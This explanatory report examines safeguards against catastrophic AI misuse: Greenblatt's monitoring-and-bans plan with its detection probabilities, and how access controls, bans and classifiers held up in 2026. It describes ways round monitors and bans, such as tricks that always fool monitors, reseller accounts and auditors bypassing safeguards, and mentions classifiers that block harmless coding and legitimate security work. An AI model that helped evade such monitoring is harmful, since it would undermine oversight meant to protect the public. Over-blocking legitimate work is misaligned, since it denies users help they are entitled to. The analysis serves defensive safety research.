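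Safety standards in other industries set a maximum probability for each level of severity, so the worst failures have to be the rarest. Aviation, for example, allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For industrial systems, Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, the strictest level of an international standard, which they say requires a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. Under rules like these, an aircraft maker can't offset a higher risk of crashing by making the reading lights more reliable.

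Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score to prevent that kind of trade. Suppose one agent scores 0.90 on each of consistency, predictability and robustness, but causes catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. Its average over the four scores is 0.92. A second agent never causes harm and scores 0.87 on each of the other three, so its average is 0.90 and it ranks below the agent that causes catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so the first agent should fail regardless of its other scores.

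A test can verify a hard constraint only down to a certain violation rate, which depends on the number of runs. In one evaluation, each agent ran five times on 26 customer-service tasks. Even if all 130 runs were independent and free of violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Such a test could not show that an agent meets aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, so a similar standard for AI would have to rely mostly on limits built into the surrounding system.

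### Managing misuse without robust models

Some researchers think companies can prevent catastrophic misuse without making their models much harder to jailbreak. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in January 2024 in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. The argument assumes that a small group without top experts would need something like many hours of advice to make a biological weapon, so it would have to send a model hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries. The company only has to catch the group once before it finishes, so it doesn't have to block every query.

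Greenblatt proposed leaving sensitive biology out of the main model's training data. Users who needed biology could apply for a separate service by proving their identity. Several automated monitors would check what they sent and received, and human experts would read the most suspicious queries. The company would ban anyone it caught and report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

The monitors could be quite poor. Suppose a group needs 100 queries, the experts read only the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries, and each dangerous query has just a 5% chance of being among them. The chance of catching the group in time is

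1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

With 200 such groups, the chance that at least one would get through is about 69%. Greenblatt answered that the company would notice long before all 200 had tried, and could shut down the service or tighten its checks once there were more than three open investigations. If the groups came one after another, the chance that any of the first four got through would be about 2.3%.

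The calculation assumes that the monitors have an independent chance of catching a group on each query. If half the groups knew a trick that always fooled the monitors, and the other half had a 10% chance of being caught on each query, the average would still be 5% per query, but only about half the groups would get caught. Greenblatt hoped that bans would keep attackers from finding such a trick, because they couldn't try many before losing access. He acknowledged that better robustness would still help considerably. It would also save money, because experts would have fewer harmless queries to read if the monitors were better at picking out dangerous ones.

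The number of queries matters even more:

| Queries the attacker needs | Chance of being caught in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, agreed with the plan for the near term but doubted it would work indefinitely. A model better than human experts might give an attacker something dangerous in a handful of queries. It would also attract governments and other well-funded attackers, who have less reason to attack a model that only matches the experts they can already hire. The commenter thought companies would eventually need a more principled solution or have to refrain from training such models.

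Greenblatt accepted the basic point. But he thought models might not become that capable until AI had already transformed the world and made human labour obsolete, so people might not have to deal with the problem themselves. His main exception was a specialised biology model that could do most of the work on its own. He suggested having a person screen every request to it, but still found the prospect "pretty scary overall".

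Hacking may be a more immediate exception. In 2024, Greenblatt thought a company could tolerate many more queries about cybercrime than about biological weapons. Letting through no more than 100,000 criminal queries might be enough to keep damage below $100 million, or $1,000 per query. Anthropic's draft severity scale, by contrast, allows a higher rating for a single output, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. If one answer can be that valuable, a monitor that catches 5% of queries is nearly useless. The commenter was right about the direction of the risk, at least for hacking.

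### How those measures have worked in practice

Companies now use most of the measures Greenblatt described. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists data filtering, monitoring and access control among five current practices.

The simplest option is to restrict access. In September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This protects against attackers who can't get in, but it also denies the model's benefits to everyone else outside the selected group. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a less drastic approach, in which the answers users can get depend on their permissions. A security professional could then get help that a stranger couldn't. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking some legitimate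 security work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to trusted users.

Checking users has proved difficult. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. A company that can't quickly check users' nationality will probably also struggle to check whether they are trustworthy.

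Bans are weak for a related reason. Gleave said that everyone he knew in China had a Claude account. Anthropic doesn't allow accounts there, but resellers make the rule easy to avoid. Greenblatt's 99.4% figure holds only if being caught once ends the attempt. If the attacker can just buy another account, a 5% detection rate means about five lost accounts over 100 queries. At $20 each, that adds $100 to the attack's cost. Gleave suggested requiring a minimum deposit, which would make replacement accounts expensive without requiring users to prove who they are. With a $1,000 deposit, the same five bans would cost $5,000.

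The government auditors' tests show the same gap between noticing an attack and stopping it. Their prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the auditors got around these safeguards with common techniques.

Quick response has worked better, at least against known attacks. After Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked it more than 99% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A fix also comes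 too late if the first successful attack is catastrophic.

Gleave has nevertheless become more optimistic. After a decade of working on robustness and mostly doubting that anyone would solve it, he now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs long, detailed help from a language model. An attacker can fool an image classifier with a small change to a picture, but misusing a chatbot requires getting it to understand a harmful request and keep helping for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. He added that it is hard to stop a jailbroken model from describing the harmful plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor can read it.

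This brings Gleave close to Greenblatt's position on biological weapons, though for partly different reasons. Greenblatt relied heavily on bans to stop attackers from practising, while Gleave puts more trust in the monitors. Improving those monitors is robustness research, so his optimism is little reason to stop that research. Gleave remains pessimistic about hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests can look almost the same.

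Neither approach protects an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it can run it without monitors or bans. Greenblatt proposed withholding the weights of models that make biological weapons much easier to build, at least until other defences are strong enough. Gleave hopes that filtering dangerous material out of the training data will help, since a user can't jailbreak a model into revealing something it never learned. But he said developers are reluctant to alter the most expensive stage of training.
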